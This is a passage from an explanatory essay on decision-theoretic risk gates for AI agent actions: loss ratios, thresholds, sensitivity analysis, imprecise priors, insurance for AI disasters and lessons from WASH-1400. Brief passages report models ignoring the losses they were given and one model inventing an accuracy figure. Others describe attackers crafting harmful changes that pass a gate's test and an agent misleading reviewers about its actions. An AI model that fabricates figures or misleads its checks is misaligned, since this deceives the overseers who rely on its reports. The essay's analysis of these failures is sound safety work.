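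| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer records exposed | 10,000 records | 100 | 0.01 per record |
| Outage | 10 hours | 40 | 4 per hour |
| Delay to staff | 40 hours | 8 | 0.2 per hour |

The last column assumes that each harm grows in proportion to its amount. Approving a change that causes a one-hour outage then has a loss of 4, and a needless block that delays someone by an hour has a loss of 0.2, so the loss ratio is 20 and the threshold is 4.8%.

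The weights are meaningful only together with the worst levels. If the team extends the worst outage from 10 hours to 100, it should give that swing a much larger weight. Someone who thinks of 40 as "how important outages are" will leave it unchanged, and an hour of outage then counts for 0.4 instead of 4. The loss ratio falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%, even though nobody's view of outages has changed. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes, so it helps to convert the weights back into trades and ask the team whether it accepts them, for example whether an hour of outage is as bad as 400 exposed records.

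### Reading the ratio off a threshold

A designer can also work backwards from a threshold already in use to the losses it implies. Blocking at 1% treats one harm as being as bad as 99 needless blocks, or $5,940 if each block costs $60. People who could not have named this figure can often tell whether it is absurd. The same conversion exposes inconsistencies between gates. A company that blocks suspicious payments at 1% and suspicious deletions at 20% treats a bad payment as 99 times as bad as a needless block, but a bad deletion as only four times as bad, and should be able to explain the difference.

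The conversion has two weaknesses. The threshold may not reflect anyone's values, for instance if a manager chose it to keep the reviewers' queue below 50 cases a day. And the implied ratio is correct only if the probabilities are accurate.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, shows how to set a threshold when a model's probabilities are unreliable. Suppose clinicians consider a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold for a referral would be one in six, or 17%. The study instead uses reviewed cases to find the threshold for each model that gives the lowest total loss at the clinicians' ratio. For a model that understates risk, that threshold might be 5%. Anyone who inferred the ratio from that threshold would get 19 to 1 and wrongly conclude that the clinicians were far more cautious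 than they are.

When nobody can defend a single loss ratio, researchers can report results for several. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) evaluates a system that decides whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. The researchers chose seven loss ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, with thresholds from 91% down to 10%. Choosing them in advance stops anyone from picking the ratio that makes the system look best.

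### Models that disregard the stated losses

If a language model makes the gate's decisions, its behaviour also implies a loss ratio, which may differ from the one in its instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured escalation thresholds from which these implied ratios can be calculated. An agent that acts only when it is at least 75% likely to be right treats an error as four times as bad as an escalation. GPT-5-mini's threshold of 53% implies a ratio of 2.1, and GPT-5-nano's threshold of 91% implies 11. Qwen3.5-9B's threshold was 56% (a ratio of 2.3), while that of a larger model in the same family was 81% (5.3). No ratio can produce the two thresholds above 100%. An operator who switches to another model from the same family may therefore change the losses by a factor of five without changing the settings.

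The researchers also stated a four-to-one ratio to GPT-5-mini, whose decisions improved more than Qwen3.5-9B's. The table gives the share of decisions that were right for that ratio:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ratio stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no ratio stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and ratio stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

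The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so their percentages are less precise. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

Training fixed Qwen3.5-9B's arithmetic when the prompt included an accuracy figure. Without one, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. At a ratio of four, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

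*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a way to find where such a decision goes wrong. A model first reports the probability of an event, given some evidence. In a fresh conversation, it receives the same evidence plus the losses, and reports a probability and an action together. If the action doesn't fit the second probability, the model has misapplied the losses. If the second probability differs from the first, mentioning the losses may have changed what the model reports as fact. Models without special training failed even at these simple two-way decisions.

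### Can the analyst leave values out?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether experts can keep value judgements out of their work. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

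Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He also argued that the same hypothesis may serve many purposes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. For example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be high enough to give it to animals but too low to give it to children. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and must again decide whether the evidence for that is good enough.

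Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with examples from earlier stages of research. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, disagreed about how many contained tumours. They had to decide how to classify borderline cases before anyone could calculate a probability from the results. Counting these cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks harm to the public.

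On Rudner's view, a vendor that ships default losses makes a moral decision for every customer who leaves them unchanged. ARF's defaults of 10 for a risky approval and 8 for a needless denial are such a decision. Jeffrey would instead have the vendor ship the probabilities and require each customer to enter the losses. This is practical for a gate because software can easily keep probabilities and losses separate. It is probably the better approach, even if some customers will enter arbitrary values just to finish setup.

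But the vendor's values still affect the probabilities, because someone at the vendor decided whether borderline actions in the training data counted as harmful, just as the pathologists decided what counted as a tumour. If those labels were lenient, the gate's probabilities will all be too low for a customer with stricter standards. A vendor that follows Jeffrey's advice should therefore publish its labelling rules too.

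### Losses that nobody enters

Under all three philosophers' positions, people who neither build nor buy the gate have no say. The easiest way to disregard their losses is to leave them out of the table, which has the same effect as entering them as zero.

A recent dispute over air pollution shows how this happens. In an analysis of new rules for gas turbines, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) stopped assigning money values to the health effects of ozone and fine particles, arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. The EPA still estimated net savings for turbine operators of $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate, but it reported the changes in pollution only in tons. The dollar total therefore includes the operators' savings but not the health effects of the pollution.

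*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the economic research institute Resources for the Future, objects that this tilts the analysis towards weaker regulation. It adds that EPA still publishes cost estimates in dollars, though they are uncertain too. EPA is right that a single figure can hide a lot of uncertainty, but it could publish a range instead, as HHS does with its low and high values for a statistical life. Similarly, a gate designer who can't say whether a privacy breach costs each customer $10 or $1,000 can run the gate with both figures. Either would be closer to the truth than leaving the loss out.

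If the operator's staff set the losses by weighing an hour of their own delay against other people's exposed records, they will probably undervalue the records. The people who would bear the harm could take part in the swing weighting, or at least see the implied trade-offs and object to them.

### When the worst case has no limit

Expected loss works well when the losses have a known upper limit. Without one, the average can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has observed. Suppose that every AI incident costs at least $1 million, and that the probability of a loss above x million dollars is x^(−k). The number k describes how quickly large losses become rare. At k = 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. For k above 1, the average loss is k / (k − 1) million dollars:

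| k | Share of incidents above $1 billion | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2 million |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | $11 million |
| 1.01 | 1 in 1,070 | $101 million |
| 1 or less | 1 in 1,000 or more | Infinite |

An analyst with records of a hundred incidents could not tell k = 1.1 from k = 1.01, but the choice changes the average loss ninefold. Capping the loss makes every average finite, but the cap can then determine the result. At k = 0.5, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion multiplies the average by ten.

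Some people would assign an infinite loss to outcomes such as human extinction. A gate that does this blocks every action with any chance of causing them. If blocking also carries a tiny chance, perhaps because the blocked action was a security fix, both options have infinite expected loss and the formula can't choose between them. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) calls such losses "protected values", which people refuse to trade against anything else. The strictest versions of the precautionary principle rely on protected values, because these versions forbid an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which in a gate would be a threshold of zero.

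Kaivanto defends a weaker form of precaution that keeps the losses finite. The regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly preventing an innovation with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If the ratio of the first to the second is small enough, the regulator should intervene without waiting for more evidence, and if it is large enough, the regulator should allow the innovation. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. When the available science can't distinguish dangerous innovations from safe ones at all, the middle range disappears and the regulator should choose the option with the lower expected loss.

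This still requires someone to estimate both costs. Kaivanto thinks regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited size and duration, can help because they limit the damage while the regulator learns. But he argues that they suit general-purpose AI models poorly, because the models have such varied possible uses that nobody can credibly identify the costs of a mistake. A gate for an agent that only edits invoices is much more likely to have a defensible loss table than a gate for the release of the underlying model. For such releases, some developers and lawmakers set limits on catastrophic risk instead of assigning it a cost.

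### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters without precedent. Since the attacks of September 2001, the US government has shared extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. In the 2026 terrorism scenario, attackers explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash, and insurers calculate how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. For one nuclear scenario, the total exceeded $240 billion. Nearly all insurers above a certain size must take part, and the whole terrorism programme costs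 the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The insurers estimate the loss assuming the attack happens, which is the figure a gate's loss table needs. This estimate doesn't measure how likely the attack is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), the theoretical version of the proposal, also asks underwriters for probabilities. One group invents detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The groups should be independent because people who have just written a vivid disaster may find it too plausible. The proposal's model adds up the losses from all events, so the estimate leaves out any event that nobody has imagined. Writing more scenarios reduces these omissions but can't eliminate them.

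An AI version would also have its own gaps. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that one AI disaster could set off others and spread worldwide, while the terrorism scenarios are local and specific. Insurers count the losses their policies cover, such as property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Harm to people without a policy would need a separate estimate, which could use the value of a statistical life.

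Ordinary insurance prices can't yet replace such an exercise. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that insurers lack data on the frequency and size of AI losses, and recommends a federal incident database. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose money if a defined disaster occurs. Developers with weaker safety practices would pay more interest, which would put a market price on their risk, though investors would still need some basis for that price.

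Even a good estimate of the total loss would be much larger than the developer's loss. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A company can't lose more than it owns, so if one worth $100 billion causes a disaster costing $1 trillion, at least $900 billion falls on insurers, governments and victims. In that case, a release gate that counted only the company's loss would set its threshold about ten times too high.

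## Sensitivity analysis: which numbers change the decision

Whether a doubtful number matters depends on the decision it feeds into. For example, a threshold that is ten times too high does no damage when the posterior is far below both that threshold and the correct one. A sensitivity analysis varies the gate's inputs and looks for decision flips, where a new input changes the decision.

### Nine versions of one gate

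Suppose an agent asks to change a production database, and the change passes a test. A harmful change is a tenth as likely as a safe one to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The gate can only approve or block. Its designer isn't sure whether the prior should be 0.1%, 1% or 5%, or whether the loss ratio should be 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Prior | Posterior | Loss ratio 10 (threshold 9.1%) | Loss ratio 100 (threshold 0.99%) | Loss ratio 1,000 (threshold 0.0999%) |
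| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.010% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 1% | 0.101% | Approve | Approve | **Block**, by a hair |
| 5% | 0.52% | Approve | Approve | **Block** |

At a prior of 1% or 5%, the decision switches from approve to block when the loss ratio rises from 100 to 1,000. At a loss ratio of 1,000, it switches when the prior rises from 0.1% to 1%. A manager who is sure that harm is at most 100 times as bad as a needless block can therefore approve the change without settling on a prior. If harm might be 1,000 times as bad, the choice of prior can change the decision.

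The manager shouldn't decide by counting seven approvals against two blocks, because the count depends on which values the designer put in the table. The decision also matters much more in one of the two blocked cells than in the other. At a prior of 5%, approving has an expected loss equal to 5.2 needless blocks, compared with 1.0 for blocking. At a prior of 1%, the losses are 1.009 and 0.999, so if a needless block costs $60, choosing the wrong option costs about 60 cents.

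The likelihood ratio is uncertain too. If the test's developers tried it on 100 harmful changes and 10 passed, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 5% to 18%. If nearly all safe changes pass, the likelihood ratio has the same range. Only the near-tie decision changes within that range, so a more precise estimate of the test's accuracy would hardly help here.

A designer can also calculate directly where the decision changes. The gate blocks when prior odds × likelihood ratio × loss ratio is greater than 1. With a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and a prior of 5%, it blocks only if harm is more than 190 times as bad as a needless block. That threshold rises to 990 at a prior of 1% and to 9,990 at 0.1%.

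### One input at a time

Many analysts would fill in only part of the table, changing one input at a time from a baseline such as a prior of 1% and a loss ratio of 100. This covers five of the nine cells. Those five include the near-tie but omit the combination of a 5% prior and a loss ratio of 1,000, the only case where approving would be a serious mistake. With a baseline prior of 0.9% instead of 1%, the analysis would show no change in the decision.

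The problem gets much worse with more inputs, as *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) shows geometrically. If three inputs are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, their possible combinations form a cube. An analyst who moves only one input away from the centre at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points reached lie within the sphere that just touches the faces, and that sphere fills about half the cube. ARF, the infrastructure gate examined earlier, has about ten hand-set constants. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. Even that is a "very generous" estimate of how much the analyst explores, according to *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), because the analyst moves along only a few lines within the sphere.

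This is a common failing. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% did not explore the input space properly. A 2017 preprint of the same review suggests that analysts keep varying one input at a time because they then know what caused any change in the output. Varying several at once is more likely to crash the model, and may produce a range of results so wide that the client would rather not see it.

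Raising the prior, the likelihood ratio or the loss ratio can only push the simple two-action gate towards blocking. The designer can therefore test it with two runs, one with every input at its lowest value and one with every input at its highest. If both runs give the same decision, so will every combination in between. This doesn't work for a gate like ARF, where rising uncertainty can turn a review into a denial and then back into a review.

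### How much each input contributes

Global methods vary all the inputs together. The best known produce Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, give two indices for an input X and an output Y, assuming that the inputs are independent:

first-order index = V( E(Y | X) ) / V(Y)

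total index = E( V(Y | all inputs except X) ) / V(Y)

E is an average and V is a variance. To compute the first-order index, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, repeats this for every value of X, and measures how much the averages vary. The index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of X. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every input except X. It is larger than the first-order index when X interacts with other inputs.

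The first-order indices for the nine-cell table can be calculated by hand. We treat the three priors as equally likely and the three loss ratios as equally likely, and count a block as 1 and an approval as 0. Two of the nine cells are blocks, so the variance of the decision is 2/9 × 7/9 = 14/81. The average decisions at the three loss ratios are 0, 0 and 2/3, with a variance of 8/81, so the first-order index of the loss ratio is 8/14, or 57%. The averages at the three priors are 0, 1/3 and 1/3, with a variance of 2/81, so the index of the prior is 2/14, or 14%. The other 29% is interaction, because the gate blocks only if both the prior and the loss ratio are high enough.

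| Output studied | Prior, first-order | Prior, total | Loss ratio, first-order | Loss ratio, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Decision | 14% | 43% | 57% | 86% |

The two rows rank the prior and the loss ratio in opposite order. Of the two inputs, only the prior affects the risk score, because the loss ratio isn't used to calculate the posterior, but the loss ratio has more effect on the decision. A large change in the score may also leave the decision unchanged. At loss ratios of 10 and 100, changing the prior makes the posterior vary by a factor of 52, and the gate approves every time. A customer therefore can't use a vendor's chart of how the risk score responds to each input to identify which inputs matter to the decision.

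For a decision with two options, the total index is closely related to how often the decision flips. Lo Piano and colleagues estimate it by running the model in pairs that differ only in X and taking half the average squared difference between the outputs. With two options, the squared difference is 1 if the decision flips and 0 otherwise. Drawing a new loss ratio at random flips the decision 30% of the time, and drawing a new prior flips it 15% of the time. With ten inputs and 1,000 starting points, the method needs 11,000 runs, which take very little time if the gate is a formula.

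The indices still depend on how likely the analyst considers each value, and they count every change in the decision equally. The near-tie that costs 60 cents contributes as much as the block that avoids a serious loss, so the expected losses are also worth reporting.

### Replacing the prior with a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis studies how Bayesian answers depend on uncertain inputs (Berger, *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, 1994). One of its main methods replaces a single prior with a set of priors and reports the lowest and highest posterior that the set produces. Berger's reason for using a set, quoted in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), is that nobody can elicit a prior without error, especially in a limited time.

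A popular choice is the ε-contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986) studied in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. Every prior in the class has the form

(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × q

where the base prior is the one the expert gave, ε is the amount of error the analyst thinks possible, and q can be any distribution in some permitted family.

For the database change, take a base prior of 1% and an ε of 5%, and let q be any probability from 0 to 100%. The prior then ranges from 0.95% to 5.95%, and the posterior after the clean test ranges from 0.096% to 0.63%. At a loss ratio of 100, the gate approves across the whole range, and would do so for any ε up to about 8%, so the designer can allow for quite a lot of error in the prior without changing the decision. At a loss ratio of 1,000, the gate approves for some priors in the range and blocks for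 others.

Choosing the set of priors is the hard part. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, lists criteria from Berger: the set should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable in problems with many unknowns. Allowing every possible prior usually gives posterior bounds of 0 and 1, even though it seems the most honest option.

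Sets of priors based on an expert's percentiles are easy to elicit, but Pericchi warns that they allow "very wild priors". The database engineer in the earlier example gave a median harm rate of 5 per 1,000 and a 95th percentile of 20 per 1,000, and the fitted Beta distribution had a mean of 0.69%. Without the Beta distribution, her two answers allow any mean from 0.33% to 6.15%. A mean of 6.15% requires the top 5% of her probability to be on a harm rate of 100%, which she surely didn't intend. If she adds that the rate can't exceed 10%, the highest possible mean falls to 1.65%. At a loss ratio of 100 and with no other evidence, that is still high enough to change the decision.

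According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), results are robust when the set of priors is described by a few adjustable parameters, but can be brittle when the set fixes only a limited number of features and leaves everything else open. A designer can avoid much of this brittleness by asking the expert about the shape of the distribution, such as whether it has a single peak.

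### What to do when the set disagrees

Robust Bayesians usually regard each prior in the set as a reasonable candidate for the right one. The theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley developed in a 1991 book, goes further and treats the whole set as a description of someone's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Every member gives heads a probability of 50% for a coin known to be fair, but their probabilities range from 0 to 100% for a coin of unknown bias. A single probability of 50% would not distinguish the two cases.

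If the priors in the set favour different options, the gate needs another rule. Troffaes (2018) compares several in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. The worst-case rule calculates each option's expected result under the prior least favourable to it and picks the option whose result is best. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one prior. If more than one option remains, the gate can refer the choice to a person.

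In the database example with a loss ratio of 1,000 and priors from 0.1% to 5%, the worst expected loss is 5.2 for approving and 1.0 for blocking, so the worst-case rule blocks the change. E-admissibility keeps both options, so the change goes to a reviewer. The worst-case rule is simpler, but for rare harms it makes almost the same decisions as a gate with a single prior at the top of the range, which is 5% here.

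The worst-case rule can choose review even when review is not the best option under any single posterior. Suppose the posterior could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, either mistake has a loss of 1, and a perfect review has a loss of 0.6. Under any single posterior, the better of approving and blocking has an expected loss of at most 0.5. But each has a worst-case expected loss of 0.7, so the worst-case rule chooses review. Troffaes has a similar example with bets on a coin, where the rule picks a bet with a guaranteed payout that is not the best choice under any probability in the set. Some people will consider this sensible caution, and others will consider it a waste of the reviewer's time.

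Critics of imprecise probability say that it leads to paralysis when the priors favour different options. Its defenders answer that sometimes the evidence really doesn't favour one option, and a theory of belief should be able to express that. A gate can also escalate the decision to a reviewer. Escalating only helps if the reviewer has or can find information that the gate lacks, because otherwise the reviewer faces the same disagreement between priors.

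A set of priors can also be too wide to learn from. If it contains every prior from 0 to 100%, the posterior still ranges from 0 to 100%, whatever the test shows. Walley accepted this as the natural consequence of claiming to know nothing, and pointed out that slightly narrower sets can give reasonable posteriors.

Adam Elga raised a further objection in 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. The worst-case rule refuses each bet on its own, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. A gate that judges requests one at a time could reject both halves of a plan that is safe as a whole. Elga later acknowledged that some decision rules avoid this problem, and a gate can also avoid it by assessing the whole plan.

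The objection most relevant to hand-set numbers is that the range of priors is itself arbitrary. Someone still has to choose 0.1% and 5%, and without evidence for either, two endpoints are harder to justify than one number. The best reply is that an expert can often defend "below 5%" even when they can't defend "exactly 1%". The designer can also report how far the prior would have to move to change the decision. At a loss ratio of 100, the database change stays approved for any prior below 9.1%, and readers can judge whether the prior is below that threshold without accepting anyone's range.

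### Decision curves

Uncertainty about the loss ratio needs different treatment because people may disagree about the ratio even when they agree on the facts. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves in 2006 to evaluate medical prediction models without choosing a single loss ratio. The method compares a model with two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one, which for a gate become "block all" and "approve all".

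The comparison uses the net benefit, which measures everything in harmful actions stopped:

net benefit = (harmful actions blocked − safe actions blocked / loss ratio) / all actions

A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of loss ratios, or over the equivalent thresholds. The auto mode classifier can illustrate it, again with 100 harmful actions in 100,000, of which it flags 83 along with about 400 safe ones. Per 100,000 actions, the net benefit is:

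| Loss ratio | Approve all | Block what the classifier flags | Block all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −317 | −99,800 |
| 10 | 0 | 43 | −9,890 |
| 100 | 0 | 79 | −899 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 82.6 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 83.0 | 90.0 |

The classifier is the best of the three policies when the loss ratio is between about 5 and about 5,800, the range found earlier. Below that range, its false alarms cause more loss than it prevents. Above it, the 17 harmful actions it misses cause so much loss that blocking everything is better. Two people can therefore agree to use the classifier even if one sets the loss ratio at 20 and the other at 2,000.

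For a gate that outputs probabilities, the analyst must also recount the results at each loss ratio, blocking the actions whose posterior exceeds the corresponding threshold. If the probabilities are badly wrong, the gate can do worse than one of the two simple policies, and this will be visible on the curve.

Decision curves still depend on how common harm is. If only 10 actions in 100,000 were harmful, both ends of the classifier's useful range would rise about tenfold, to roughly 48 and 58,600. For rare harms, the analyst should draw the curve for several harm rates.

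### What another measurement is worth

When the decision depends on an uncertain fact, the designer must choose whether to investigate it. The value of information is the expected loss that better information would avoid, and it is the most the designer should spend on investigating.

Suppose the loss ratio for the database change is 1,000, a needless block costs $60, and the designer considers the three priors equally likely. After a clean test, the average posterior is about 0.21%. The expected loss from approving is equal to 2.1 needless blocks, compared with 1.0 for blocking, so the gate blocks. If the designer learned that the prior was really 0.1%, the gate would approve instead, and the expected loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.1 needless blocks, saving $54. Learning that the prior was 1% or 5% would not change the decision. Since there is a one-in-three chance that the prior is 0.1%,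 the information is worth $18 per request, or $18,000 a year for 1,000 similar requests.

Checking the outcomes of 500 past changes would provide nearly all of this value. On average, about 0.5 of them would be harmful if the rate is 0.1%, and 25 if it is 5%, so the two rates are easy to tell apart. Confusing 0.1% with 1% is more likely but adds little expected loss, because at 1% the gate's options have nearly equal expected loss. At $6 per check, the study costs $3,000 and is clearly worthwhile. At a loss ratio of 100, it would be worth nothing, because the gate approves under all three priors.

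I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, someone with a single prior can always expect to benefit from free information. With a set of priors, this can fail. Suppose exactly half of a batch of actions are harmful, and a detector sorts them perfectly into codes A and B, but nobody has any idea which code means "harmful". Before the reading, every prior in the set gives an action a 50% probability of harm. After it, whichever code appears, the probabilities range from 0 to 100%. Statisticians call this dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an equivalent puzzle with a painted coin and suggests that the wider range is less strange than it looks, because updating each prior on the reading gives a reasonable result. A gate's designer should therefore find out what the codes mean before collecting more readings.

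### Who chose the ranges

All these methods take the ranges as given, so whoever chooses the ranges can influence the result. Someone who wanted the database change approved could use loss ratios of 1, 10 and 100, and the gate would approve it in all nine cells. An opponent of the change could add a loss ratio of 10,000, at which the gate blocks it under every prior.

Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis to models that inform policy, where modelling choices may serve someone's interests. In a 2017 preprint, Lo Piano and colleagues describe it as a way to investigate whether a model's conclusions are relevant and plausible. Among other things, the auditor checks whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty in the inputs. The preprint cites the economist Edward Leamer's warning that modellers may "massage" the inputs until the output falls in a more convenient range.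 For a gate, an auditor can ask who set each range, whether they did so before seeing the decisions, and whether they used an elicitation procedure. The auditor can also ask whether the people who would bear the harm had any say in the range of loss ratios.

Inputs that the analyst never varied need as much attention, because the results don't reflect any uncertainty about them. The nine-cell table holds the likelihood ratio at 0.1, which assumes that harmful changes encountered in use resemble the ones the developers tested. An attacker who knows the test can write a harmful change that passes it as reliably as a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a clean result is no evidence of safety and the gate should block in five of the nine cells instead of two.

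## What engineering learned from quantified risk assessment

Quantified risk assessment, also called probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how likely a complex system is to fail by combining the failure rates of its parts. Its best-known tool, the fault tree, dates from missile and aircraft projects of the 1960s. Engineers used such methods to calculate the probability of accidents that had never happened, and some of their worst errors came from assumptions they did not vary.

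### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, branching on whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure back to its possible causes. It joins causes with AND if the failure needs all of them and with OR if any one is enough. For independent causes, AND multiplies the probabilities, and OR roughly adds them if they are small. Analysts often use fault trees to calculate the probabilities for the branches of an event tree.

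Suppose a cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year. Either of two pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails to start one time in 100. The path through the event tree on which the pipe leaks and both pumps fail has an annual probability of

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

This assumes that the second pump is no more likely to fail when the first one has. But suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump, such as a technician who leaves all the valves closed. The fault tree for "no pump starts" then needs a third event:

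shared fault OR (pump A fails by itself AND pump B fails by itself)

The shared fault has a probability of 0.001, and each pump fails by itself with a probability of 0.009. The total is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108, instead of the 0.0001 that independence gives. With more pumps, the gap widens:

| Number of pumps | Annual risk if failures are independent | Annual risk if one failure in ten is shared |
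| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 930,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Adding the third pump makes the plant a hundred times safer if the pumps fail independently, but lowers the risk by only about 7% if they share faults. With shared faults, the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 1,000. Each pump fails one time in 100 under either assumption, so records of individual pumps can't be used to tell which assumption is right. In an AI gate, the shared fault could be the agent's misleading description of what it is doing, if the classifiers and the human reviewer all rely on it.

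### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators originally judged reactor safety without calculating probabilities. They relied on a set of accidents that a design had to withstand, conservative engineering, and several layers of protection, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. But the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) historian Thomas Wellock writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a three-year, $3 million study under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine, a member of the Commission's staff. Engineers usually call it by its report number, WASH-1400.

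Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to find the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core, and estimated how often each would occur and how many people it would harm. The NRC, which had by then taken over reactor regulation, published the final report in October 1975. It said in its press release (quoted in NRC 1979, a later policy statement) that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion per year.

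After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were generally "greatly understated". There was too little data on many failures. The study's team had also failed to quantify common-cause failures, such as a technician leaving all the valves closed, and the group considered some of the study's statistics questionable. The executive summary gave readers too little idea of these uncertainties. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors*, the presenter asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but impossible to check, and Lewis agreed.

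The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, was more confident. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, it argued that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by less than a factor of four.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still let its staff use the methods to compare designs and rank accident sequences. But staff could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis. A risk gate needs absolute probabilities because it compares a posterior with a threshold. A ranking of actions by risk helps a reviewer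 decide which to examine first, but not whether to approve any of them.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. WASH-1400 had found that small coolant leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The commissions that investigated it called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered the method important for licensing, new designs and inspections. Wellock thinks it helped that analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer.

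The accident supported the study's structure much more than its numbers. The study had estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years (Apostolakis, 2003, *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*). American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by 1979, and even over 500 reactor-years, those rates give only a 0.5% to 5% chance of such an accident. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but it counts against the utilities' view that the figures were pessimistic.

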